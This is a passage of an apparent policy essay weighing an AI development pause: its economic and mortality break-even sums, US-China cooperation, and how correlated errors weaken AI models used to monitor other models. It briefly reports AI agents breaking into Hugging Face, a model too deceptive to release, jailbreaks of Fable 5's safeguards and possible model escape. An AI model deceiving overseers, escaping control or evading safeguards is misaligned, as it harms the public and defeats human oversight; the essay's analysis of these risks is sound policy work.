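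Restricting chips or protecting research secrets gives the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. In Gan's example, halving diffusion lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But these measures also support the Chinese view that the United States wants to hold China back. They may be easier to combine with an agreement if China gets something in return, as poorer countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

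The two governments have managed narrower agreements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A new hotline for AI incidents offers another modest form of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between the two capitals had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI hotline could help if a model escaped and attacked computers in the other country, because the government under attack might otherwise think it was deliberate. It would not reveal a secret training run, but officials who use it for accidents would at least know whom to call about a suspected breach.

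### What the public and researchers want

American opinion is much more favourable to restraint than American policy is. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup combined safety and data security in one option and didn't ask about a halt.

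The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked a more direct question in a poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. The 64% combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, so it overstates how much they agree. Neither question specified what China would do in the meantime, so the answers do not show how many Americans would support the United States stopping alone.

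Researchers seem warier of a halt. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about 70% opposed halting research aimed at human-level general AI until there are ways to control it fully. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and some supporters of a pause would also reject full control as a condition for resuming research. Researchers do not oppose regulation in general. Of 1,013 American AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2024, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58% of 5,410 members of the public.

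All of these surveys came before the break-ins and cancelled releases of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. Public support could help a government sign an agreement and accept its drawbacks. It would do less to keep a rival country in the agreement, especially one whose citizens have little say over whether it cheats.

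## Counting what a pause gives up and what it must buy

In Gan's game between two countries, the gain from a joint pause was an assumption. To judge a real pause, a government would have to estimate what people would lose by waiting and how much safer the wait would make them.

### What belongs in the estimate

The estimate compares a future in which developers keep building more capable models with one in which they stop for a year and then resume. Most proposals leave existing models in use, so both futures include those models and the benefits people have yet to get from them. A hospital, for example, could keep adopting a diagnostic system that works today. The loss is what newer models would have added, minus whatever people manage to do with the old ones in the meantime.

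The cost of using existing models can change too. Limits on chip production would make them more expensive, while developers that stopped training would have spare chips for customers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a case in which customers are worse off. A developer whose compute doubles every six months puts all of it into safety research for a year, then resumes the research path it had planned. By then its compute has quadrupled, so research that would have taken half its compute takes an eighth. If the rest also goes to safety, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research were about 45% more productive, the developer could keep the danger under the same monthly limit while customers lost only 4.1% of that value. Over the first two years, though, customers would lose all of the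 value in the first case and about half in the second.

Different rules also postpone the benefits by different amounts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run adds only two or three days of delay, because the company's other research continues. Dangerous abilities are delayed by similar amounts, so a measure that sacrifices few benefits usually gains little time.

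### Lives, growth, science, defence and money

About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, has similar hopes for medicine. If they are right, the greatest harm from a pause would by far be the deaths that earlier AI could have prevented. Nobody knows what share of deaths AI would prevent, or when.

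Slower growth is easier to quantify, at least for an assumed case. Suppose new models would add one percentage point a year to world economic growth. A one-year delay to that extra growth would lower output by about 1% in every later year. At the economy's present size, that is around $1.2 trillion a year.

A pause would also delay scientific results, but most of their value is already counted under health and growth, and counting it again would overstate the loss. Understanding the world sooner is valuable in itself, but that value is hard to weigh against lives.

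It is uncertain whether a pause would help or hurt defence against misuse. Stronger models could help defenders repair software or recognise a new pathogen, but a pause that held everywhere would also keep those models from attackers. If some countries kept developing AI, defenders elsewhere might face attackers with better tools. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development that the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise during a slowdown, as AI gives more people the relevant skills. On the other side, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

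The cost of a pause excludes money that companies have already spent, because they can't recover it whether or not they pause. The cost is the difference between what companies would have earned by using their chips to train new models and what they can earn by using them to run old ones. If a $35 billion data centre wears out in five years and a pause halves the value of its work, a year's pause loses about $3.5 billion. Share prices could fall by far more, but part of that fall would reflect profit that companies would have taken from customers or rivals.

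### The break-even sum

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, or 31 million a year, and that a pause postpones its arrival by one year. Then 31 million people die whom AI would have saved. Most of them die some time after the pause, because today's models could not have saved them anyway. If AI kills everyone instead, 8.2 billion people die, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. In lives now existing, the pause breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by

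31 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.38%,

or about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk was 10%, the pause would have to bring it down to 9.6%.

The table shows the share of the initial extinction risk that a one-year pause must remove to break even. This share depends on how high the initial risk is and how many deaths AI would prevent.

| Initial extinction risk | AI prevents 62 million deaths a year | 31 million | 6.2 million |
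|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 38% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. To offset 31 million deaths, a year's pause would have to reduce a 5% risk by about a thirteenth. It would have to reduce a 1% risk by more than a third, which is a lot to expect from one year's work. People who disagree about the initial risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause even if they agree about what AI could do for medicine.

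The reduction in risk has to be net of any risk the pause adds, for example by letting a less careful country catch up or by ending with a sudden jump in capability.

Lost growth raises the break-even. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses American estimates in which a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. On that basis, permanently losing 1% of consumption is as bad as a 0.17% chance of extinction (1% ÷ 6). Adding this to the figure for deaths brings the break-even to about 0.55 percentage points.

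### The same sum in life-years

Counting deaths treats a patient of 90 and a child of five alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose that each death AI prevents adds 20 years of life, while extinction takes at least 40 years from the average person alive. The break-even is then no more than

(31 million × 20) ÷ (8.2 billion × 40) = 0.19%.

If each prevented death adds only ten years, the figure is 0.09%.

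Bostrom supposes that people with access to superintelligence would live about 1,400 years. In that case, anyone killed by AI would lose 1,400 years, as would a patient who died of disease, and the break-even returns to 0.38%. Comparing 1,400 years for each patient with 40 for each victim of AI wrongly gives a break-even of 13%, because it counts the long life as a loss only when disease kills someone.

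Counting life-years includes a benefit that counting deaths leaves out. Even if a pause does nothing for safety, it gives everyone another year before the danger arrives. If the extinction risk is 10%, that year is worth 820 million life-years on average. The patients lose about 560 million, which is 31 million × 20 years × the 90% chance that AI would have gone well. With these inputs, a pause that does nothing for safety still saves more life-years than it loses once the risk exceeds 7%. With lives of 1,400 years, the extra year hardly matters.

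### Bostrom's best time to launch

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In it, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

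These limits reveal little about a pause, which is a decision to launch later. In a fuller version, safety work reduces the risk every year, and Bostrom looks for the best moment to stop waiting. The assumptions imply that waiting pays as long as

s × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁,

where p is the present risk, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The left side is the risk that another year of waiting would remove. The right side is mainly the share of people who would die while they waited for a launch that would have succeeded.

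| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait, and if it goes very fast, a year or two is enough. Waits of a decade make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

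Bostrom's death rate is too high, which makes these waits too short. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but only about 0.76% of people die each year because most are far from old age. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth every year, the best wait is 8.1 months at Bostrom's death rate and about 11 years at the actual one. The right answer is somewhat less than 11 years, since the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers, but this correction lengthens the pause from months to years.

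### Stopping early or late

Bostrom favours developing the dangerous system quickly and then pausing briefly before its full release. Once researchers have the system, they can study it in confinement and use it to help with safety work, so that work should progress rapidly at first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which the risk falls at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly afterwards. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how fast to develop the system, having it sooner than planned is often best.

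This is close to the opposite of what PauseAI wants, and it would be very demanding for governments. They would have to impose the pause when the system was most valuable, with a dangerous model already on a company's servers, and catch any cheating within weeks. Bostrom acknowledges that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Gan's model usually favours an early pause. A 12-month pause reduces risk most if it begins at the start of the model's 18-month period, because what researchers learn early helps protect every later AI model. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best starting point moves to month 9.2 only if half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. So whether to pause early or late depends largely on whether lessons from today's AI models will apply to their successors.

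### Discounting and caution

Economists often give less weight to benefits further in the future. Without discounting, the 1,400-year life in Bostrom's model is worth 35 times as much as the 40-year one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is worth only about 1.8 times as much. Discounting shrinks the benefit of launching but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon, so waiting looks better. But if life after superintelligence would also be much more pleasant, discounting favours getting there sooner.

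Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, which suggests that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many. The next table shows how each assumption changes how long it is best to wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
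| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Risk aversion matters even more in Jones's model, where AI brings wealth rather than longer life. In the main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a planner chooses when to switch it off for good. The best time to stop comes when

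value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10.

The ratio on the left starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years. By then, people consume 55 times as much as at the start, if they have survived a 33% risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones's planner accepts much greater risks when AI also reduces mortality, since extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

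In Jones's main example, waiting cannot make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases where the original results had not.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, some sectors that adopt the technology cannot go back, and society learns about the danger only by seeing whether disasters happen over time. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster as good experience accumulates. If the possible damage grows with the technology's benefits, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This supports caution about using AI, but most pauses don't restrict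 use. It supports stopping development only to the extent that building an AI model is itself hard to undo, for example because someone could steal it.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for other work. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, humanity's survival matters far more than how many people alive today die of disease. Even then, a slight reduction in extinction risk from AI would not necessarily justify a pause, because AI could also protect humanity from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

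Carlsmith puts those threats at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove them completely, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the figure for present lives. The break-even rises with the danger from these other threats during the pause. If they amounted to 1% a year, it would be 1 percentage point, and concern for future people would be a reason to hurry.

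*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from AI. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept more, because they will die anyway if AI does not save them. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent, even though at 58 he has more to gain personally from an early launch than most people do.

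### What the results of 2026 suggest

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Better diagnosis could clearly save many lives, but this system already exists, so a pause wouldn't stop hospitals from using it. We can't tell from these scores how many people would live longer, because a correct diagnosis helps only patients who can get an effective treatment.

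Much of the time it takes to develop a drug goes to testing and approval. Insilico Medicine spent about 18 months getting from a biological target to rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI and named as a drug candidate in 2021. It gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. On this schedule, testing and approval take at least eight years, so a model that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the roughly ten-year process by about a year and a half.

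Scientists report a similar problem in other fields. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, but growing backlogs are what one would expect if ideas have become easier to generate and experiments have not become easier to run.

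### Whether slow adoption makes delay cheaper

Even if a drug needs eight years of trials, a pause that delays their start by a year usually means the drug reaches patients a year later. Suppose AI's medical benefits build up steadily over 20 years, until it prevents 31 million deaths a year. If this process starts a year late, 1.55 million more people die in each of those 20 years, or 31 million in total. Slow adoption spreads the loss out but does not reduce it, unless we discount future deaths. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss would count as about 23 million deaths.

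The loss from a pause is smaller when something other than AI limits progress. If laboratories propose 150 promising drugs a year and trials have room for 100, another year with the old models would still fill the trials. Governments could also use the pause to expand trial capacity. The loss would come mainly from testing worse candidates, which could still be serious because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a better model might pick more that succeed.

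*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a dispute among researchers about how far such obstacles would slow the adoption of more capable systems. On one view, regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes, just as electricity took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity. On the other view, advanced AI, unlike electricity, could adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own use.

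Nothing documented in the 2026 evidence comes close to preventing half of all deaths. If a pause began soon, people could also still gain plenty of unused benefits from existing models. For the next year or two, 0.4 points therefore looks like a high estimate of what a year's delay needs to achieve. It could be too low if, without a pause, AI would soon reverse ageing or economic growth would accelerate sharply.

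### What safety researchers could do with the time

Amodei hopes researchers could use an extra year or two to learn from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. They could train models to behave as intended, test them and improve interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. A slowdown would also give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

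Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and two years of such work halve it. The risk falls by 5 percentage points, more than six times the 0.76 points that a two-year pause needs to break even, measured in present lives. If the risk is 1% and the same work halves it, the risk falls by only half a point, which is not enough to break even.

Carlsmith works out a break-even of 0.1 to 1 percentage point per year of delay and thinks safety work could easily achieve this for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Human safety researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the work, but even they will need time. Carlsmith would rather have standards that developers must meet at every new level of capability than a single pause followed by an unchanged race. Because waiting is also dangerous, Carlsmith thinks demanding near-certainty before development resumes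 could do more harm than good.

Gan gives a formula for what each month adds:

value of a month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting.

In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. To break even in present lives, it needs to lower the chance by only 0.03 points. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the same formula would give a reduction of about 0.4 points. Late in the period, the value of a pause turns negative because the model people would be living with during it is already so dangerous.

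These results depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, even though they look overwhelming. Gan assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured the rate, and it could be far lower.

### How the time could go to waste

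Safety research might make little progress during a pause because the problem is too hard or developers put their effort elsewhere. If it makes none, slowing development can raise the risk by keeping dangerous models in use for longer at each level of capability. In Gan's scenario, when safety research is useless, a limit on research compute that stretches development from 18 months to 30 adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Even then, a full stop near the start can lower the risk, because the developer accumulates compute and later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That result assumes rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which people worried about an overhang would deny.

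Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. Making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research quickly and negotiate an international slowdown. A short pause could still pass the break-even test without making AI safe. Carlsmith describes a more pessimistic position, that alignment research on today's kind of AI is hopeless or likely to speed up dangerous progress. People who hold it would use the time to enhance human abilities, or give up on advanced AI altogether. Their pause would have to last much longer, and the losses from it would grow each year. Some researchers argue that the most useful safety work needs stronger models than a pause would allow.

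Money and chips alone may not speed up safety research much. In Gan's model, a developer that moves all its capability-research compute to safety has 11 times as much compute for safety as before but learns only 2.16 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. The diminishing returns are also an assumption, but a plausible one, since extra chips do not supply new ideas or experienced researchers. Governments that wanted results from a pause would need to recruit and train people before it began. They would also have to stop companies from presenting preparations for the next model as safety work, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

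Bostrom's model is a reason to decide the length of a pause as evidence comes in, rather than beforehand. Developers would launch a system sooner if it kept passing its safety tests and later if it kept failing. A government could likewise pause development for a year and renew the pause only if safety research was making progress. No existing test can detect a change of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of human extinction, so officials would have to look for cruder signs of progress, such as whether researchers had become better at catching models that deceive them.

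## Spreading the research

Safety research may also go faster if more people do it, with or without a pause. A developer's staff know its models best, but they work under release deadlines and tend to test for faults they already expect. Supporters of distributed research, in which many independent groups work on AI and AI safety, think outsiders would find much of what those employees miss. But some ways of involving more people also give them the power to release something dangerous.

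### What outsiders can add

Groups that work separately tend to use different methods. One may question a model at length while another examines the activity inside its network, where a fault that never shows up in conversation may be obvious. Separate groups can also repeat each other's safety tests, which may reveal that a reassuring result came from a bug or a lucky choice of questions.

Most outsiders use a closed model through an online service that returns its answers and little else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some alignment and interpretability research needs the model's parameters, or weights, which such a service does not provide. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can also compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. They still cannot repeat the training, which requires the original data and code.

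Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, argued in 2023 that safety researchers need to work with capable models and that a pause would prevent this. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch how it fails and correct it. Belrose thought alignment research worked the same way. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory and small experiments. Belrose judged that much of this work had achieved little or had misled people.

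Belrose also thought AI models were easier to correct than people or animals, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. Belrose expected the training algorithm to weaken any secret plan to do harm, since such a plan would not help the model score well. But if a model behaves well whenever someone scores it, the algorithm has no error to reduce. OpenAI had full access to the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra and still ended up with a model too deceptive to release.

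The break-ins of 2026 support a narrower version of the argument, because researchers limited to GPT-4 would have had no such behaviour to study. A pause beginning now would leave researchers with much more capable models than Belrose had in mind. The argument is also stronger for giving outsiders access to capable models than for letting them build their own, because a research group can learn from a model somebody else trained.

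Belrose considered alignment and capability research almost inseparable. If that is right, the draft treaty's ban on research that advances general AI would also stop some safety work, and the many small groups outside the big companies would probably find it hardest to get exemptions.

### Defences that don't depend on keeping AI scarce

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, assume that dangerous people will get hold of capable AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open weights.

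They think nonproliferation is brittle. If someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on scarcity has few other defences ready. Concentration also means that an attacker who finds one flaw in a widely used model can exploit every application built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build leading models, only their researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

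Resilience means putting obstacles in many places. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also require many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government is bad at.

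Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies they think would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers. They treat open model releases separately, because these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would cautiously allow such releases for now and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

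Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. Companies learned to patch their software faster after each wave of computer worms, but nobody could learn from a first serious loss of control over AI if it killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is wrong to picture AI as a superintelligence that could do this, and their case for resilience will seem much stronger to readers who agree.

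Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would choose more carefully which technologies to spread. *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", proposes speeding up the ones that protect people without putting a central authority in charge. In Buterin's imagined example, a new virus appears in 2042. People update their pocket air testers to detect it, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine within weeks by following open-source instructions. The outbreak dies away when 60% of people respond to a warning by wearing a mask or staying at home.

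Buterin criticises enthusiasts who spread technology without asking whether it favours attackers. Where attack is easier than defence, decentralisation can end in repeated disasters or in rule by whoever offers protection. Buterin also takes seriously the objection that good defences might take fifty years to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. The essay's first remedy is legal liability, perhaps extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. That would give them a reason to secure it.

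If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a device that stops them from running unless three major international bodies sign a permission every week. So a prominent advocate of decentralisation would accept central control of compute in an emergency. This would work only on chips built with the device, so manufacturers would have to install it years before anyone needed it.

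### Two sums

Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and that each independent checker has a 30% chance of finding it. A single checker misses it 70% of the time. Five checkers all miss it with a probability of

0.7^5 = 17%.

Now suppose that several developers could each launch a dangerous system, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If there are five developers, the chance that at least one launches is

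1 − 0.95^5 = 23%.

With fifty developers, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is 92%. One successful checker can protect everyone, but it takes only one mistaken developer to endanger them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the second effect the unilateralist's curse. It needs no greed or malice. In their model, every agent wants to act only if the result would be good for everybody, and each estimates the value of acting with some random error. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

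P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive, and the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it, and the person who made that estimate is the one who acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it harmless for it to happen.

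One remedy is for each agent to be more cautious when others could also act. In one version of the model, an agent in a group of four should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Another remedy is a majority vote. If five developers each wrongly approve a dangerous launch 5% of the time, requiring three approvals instead of one cuts the chance that the launch goes ahead from 23% to about 0.1%.

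The curse also applies to vetoes. If fifty checkers could each block a launch, and each independently misjudged a safe system as unsafe 5% of the time, they would block 92% of safe systems. Buterin's chips would need all three signatures, so any one signing body could stop them. That may suit an emergency brake, but it would be a poor way to approve ordinary products. A report of a flaw should therefore start an investigation by someone with authority to stop the launch, rather than stop it automatically.

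People who act alone sometimes do a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in the past may have been too deferential, in which case the curse would have offset another bias.

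For AI, the whistleblower objection mainly supports letting more people check models. An employee who reveals a hidden fault increases the number of people who can find flaws, whereas one who publishes the model's weights increases the number who can launch it. A government therefore doesn't have to choose between many groups and few. It can let fifty groups test a model, allow only a few developers to release one, and require those developers to follow a common procedure.

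### When everyone makes the same mistake

Both sums assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. In practice researchers read the same papers, use the same tests and often get AI models to do the checking. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for a panel of nine AI models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's number of effective independent votes is

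k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

The same correlation changes both of the earlier calculations. If all the groups reach the same verdict, right or wrong, 39% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time, the correlation between any two of them is 0.39.

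| Number of groups | All checkers miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, if correlated | Someone launches, if independent | Someone launches, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 17% | 38% | 23% | 16% |
| 10 | 3% | 29% | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 27% | 92% | 58% |

When errors are correlated, each extra checker helps less and each extra developer adds less risk. But the chance of missing the flaw never falls below 27%, however many similar checkers join, while the chance of a launch keeps rising with every new developer. When the developers err together, they all launch at once. Correlation would raise the chance that a three-out-of-five vote lets a dangerous system through from 0.1% to about 2%, but the vote is still much safer than letting each developer decide alone.

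Nobody has measured how strongly laboratories' errors about safety are correlated, and the figure of 0.39 comes from AI models judging sentences. Human checkers may be more independent than AI models. On Kohli's three sets of sentences, the AI panel had 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, while human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8.

AI checkers may also make more similar mistakes as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported the same trend and warned that people may rely more on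 AI oversight just as the models' mistakes become more similar.

Hiring a checker from another company is therefore only a partial solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

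p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one comparison, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The formula helps to explain these results by showing that accuracy can matter more than variety. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they both accept 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and improving each checker so that it accepts only 7% lowers it to 2.8%.

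Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. But the test misses the error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent.

### Faults found from outside

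Gorbett and colleagues, who work for a bank and a university, could compare the internal activity of 15 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, because the developers had published the weights. Their result matters to the leading companies, which use AI models to watch other AI models. The result is good evidence that outsiders with access to weights can discover weaknesses in a safety method, but it doesn't show that they would find a particular danger in the newest closed model before its release.

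The Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards in June came closer to that, although the model was already on sale. The outside check had worked, but officials still had to judge how serious the finding was.

In the summer of 2025, rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models, partly to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that models trained to reason in steps resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

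A rival company has the skill to test a frontier model and little reason to be lenient. But these tests covered models that were already publicly available, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. The two companies also train their models in similar ways and may overlook the same problems. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that both still saw value in the exchange in 2026.

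Both companies are also expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and about how independent the evaluators are. If a developer chooses who tests its model and what they may see, the testers' errors are likely to resemble the developer's. Embedded evaluators would see more, but they too would need protection from the company they evaluate.

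### Open-weight models and their safeguards

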